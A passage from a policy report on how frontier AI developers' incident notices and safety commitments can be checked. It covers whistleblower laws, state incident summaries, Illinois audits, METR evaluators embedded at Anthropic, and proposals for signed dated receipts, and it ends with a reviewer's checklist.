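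The Index, too, mostly measures what companies say. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. OpenAI's results varied with the question. Wang and colleagues gave it a point for letting a government institute test its models, but it told the Future of Life Institute that it had no rule requiring it to notify such an institute. Both can be true because an institute learns only what its tests reveal, and the company may know more.

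### Whistleblowers

An employee may know that a company never sent a notice. California has protected some of these employees since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Illinois will do so from January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

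The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who saw the evidence would have to rely on general whistleblower law. Covered employees can go to state or federal authorities, or to certain people within the company, but the Act does not protect disclosures to journalists.

Failing to send an incident report violates the Act, so an employee can safely report it. It is less clear whether an employee can safely report a broken promise to brief CAISI, because the briefing was voluntary. But California can fine a large developer for not following its own published safety framework, and Illinois will be able to from 2028. Breaking the promise could therefore be a violation if the company wrote it into that framework, but probably not if it appeared only in a blog post. For Anthropic, reviewers should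 check whether a promise is in the Frontier Compliance Framework or only in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

The Illinois Act also seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Until legislators fix this, an employee should ask the state how it will keep a report confidential.

Legal protection may not be enough to make people speak up. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

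### Counts of incidents

California is scheduled to produce an anonymised summary of incident reports every year, starting in January 2027. Illinois must produce its first summary by January 1, 2029, two years after its reporting rules take effect.

A count of zero in California would suggest that OpenAI did not report the Hugging Face attack, or that the Office of Emergency Services had not yet reviewed its report. Readers would learn much less from a count of three, because they would not know which companies had reported or what those companies had left out. The office can also review incidents reported by members of the public, so the total may include some that no developer disclosed. To fix this, the office could count developers' reports separately, and it could also state how many arrived within 15 days.

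### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes.

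The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which covers the safety framework, the transparency reports and the regular summaries of risk from internal use. The auditor should therefore find out whether the company sent those summaries to the state. But the duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in Section 15, so the auditor does not have to check whether each report was on time, though they will have to look at how the company's framework deals with incidents.

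This may be an oversight. Elsewhere in the Act, Illinois will accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own only if that standard includes independent audits of incident reporting. The state would therefore require a federal standard to include a check that its own law does not clearly require. Legislators could fix this by requiring the audit to cover Section 15.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the Act does not define the "internal controls" the auditor must assess, and that developers have discretion over redactions. Developers must explain each redaction as far as they safely can. If state officials ask for the report, the developer can still give them a redacted version, so the officials may have to trust the auditor on the most sensitive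 points.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same (ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*). Anthropic acted first, announcing on October 15 that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessors have (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*).

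METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes this as the highest of three levels for evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, do limited reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission.

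METR's team could learn a lot about Anthropic's sharing. For example, it might see when Anthropic decided that a model had crossed a threshold and compare that with the date of any notice. But Anthropic withholds customer data, most details of model architecture and communications covered by attorney-client privilege. The last exception matters because lawyers usually decide whether an event meets a legal definition. METR might see an incident and any report Anthropic sent, but not the legal advice that led the company to report late or not at all.

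Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot read everything a frontier developer produces, so "something goes unreviewed".

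He is right about the volume, but checking notices is a smaller job than judging every risk. Suppose a company had 40 events in a year that might have required a notice, and it failed to send four required notices. An evaluator who examined 10 of the events at random would have a 70% chance of finding at least one failure, and examining 20 would raise that chance to 95%. The evaluator must choose the events from the company's incident logs and test results, because a list of the notices it sent would leave out the four it didn't send.

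OpenAI does not seem to have announced an embedded team yet. In October it was still promising a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Most of the other checks are also still to come.

| Check | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California's whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
| California's summary of incidents | First one due January 1, 2027 |
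| Illinois's whistleblower protection | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's independent audits | Start January 1, 2028 |
| Illinois's summary of incidents | First one due by January 1, 2029 |
| Evaluators embedded at Anthropic | Six METR employees, announced October 15, 2026 |
| Evaluators embedded at OpenAI | Promised |

### Does sharing have to be secret?

Wang and colleagues argue that companies that make public commitments should show publicly how they keep them. Otherwise a company can take credit for a promise without changing anything. They suggest that each company publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what it did. They also think most companies could disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security.

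The opposing argument is that companies will tell officials less if they expect the public to hear it. An engineer might mention an early, uncertain sign of danger in a private call but leave it out of a document that journalists could read. Some details would also help attackers or competitors, which is why Anthropic says it prefers to give a few evaluators deep access. And a company may not be free to publish what it shares with a government, especially if the government classifies it.

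These are good reasons to keep the contents of a notice secret, but much weaker reasons to hide forever that a company sent one. OpenAI kept working with UK AISI after the Astra findings, which suggests that companies can tolerate some publicity, though that is only one case.

Even the date of a notice can reveal something about an unreleased model. If it became public that a company had notified CAISI about such a model in March, competitors would guess that the model was powerful and investors might worry. A company that expected this might not send the notice.

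A dated receipt could deal with most of this problem. The company would run its notice through a hash function, which turns a document into a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a word. It should add random characters to the notice first, so that nobody can work out a short text by testing guesses against the string. The agency would sign and date the string when it received the notice, and the company would publish the signed string after the model's release. An auditor could later hash the original notice again and check that the strings matched. The receipt would prove that the notice arrived on that date and that nobody had changed it since, but not that it was complete or honest.

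Regular filing would hide the timing even better. If every developer had to send a notice each quarter, even when it had nothing to report, a receipt would not suggest that anything was wrong. California's summaries of internal risk already follow roughly this pattern. The state could publish a list of the companies that filed on time without revealing what they wrote.

Aggregate counts are easier to publish but less informative to outsiders, especially with so few developers. If an agency covers only five companies and receives two reports in total, the companies have little anonymity, yet readers still cannot tell which ones did not report. Counts would work best for the FMF, whose members may exchange many warnings a year.

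Only someone who can see a company's records can tell whether it failed to send a required notice. That requires a confidential audit, with a public conclusion on whether the company sent every required notice on time. The main weakness is that the auditor may not be independent, because the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Combining audits with receipts signed and dated by the agency would be the most convincing, since the auditor could compare the receipts with the company's records.

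### A reviewer's checklist

Some of this evidence is confidential. A reviewer who cannot see it can ask whether an independent auditor has, and what the auditor concluded.

| Ask for | What it would prove |
|---|---|
| Dated copies of the company's policy and legal framework | Which promises applied on the day in question, and whether the law could enforce them |
| The record of when staff discovered the incident or decided that a threshold applied | When the deadline started |
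| A dated acknowledgement from the recipient | The notice arrived, and whether it was on time |
| The notice itself | Whether it contained enough detail for the recipient to act |
| The recipient's questions or follow-up | Somebody read it |
| An auditor's comparison of incident logs and test results with the notices sent | Whether notices were missing, within the limits of the sample |
| For a warning between companies, the dates on which the recipient received it and fixed the problem | The warning reached a company that used it |
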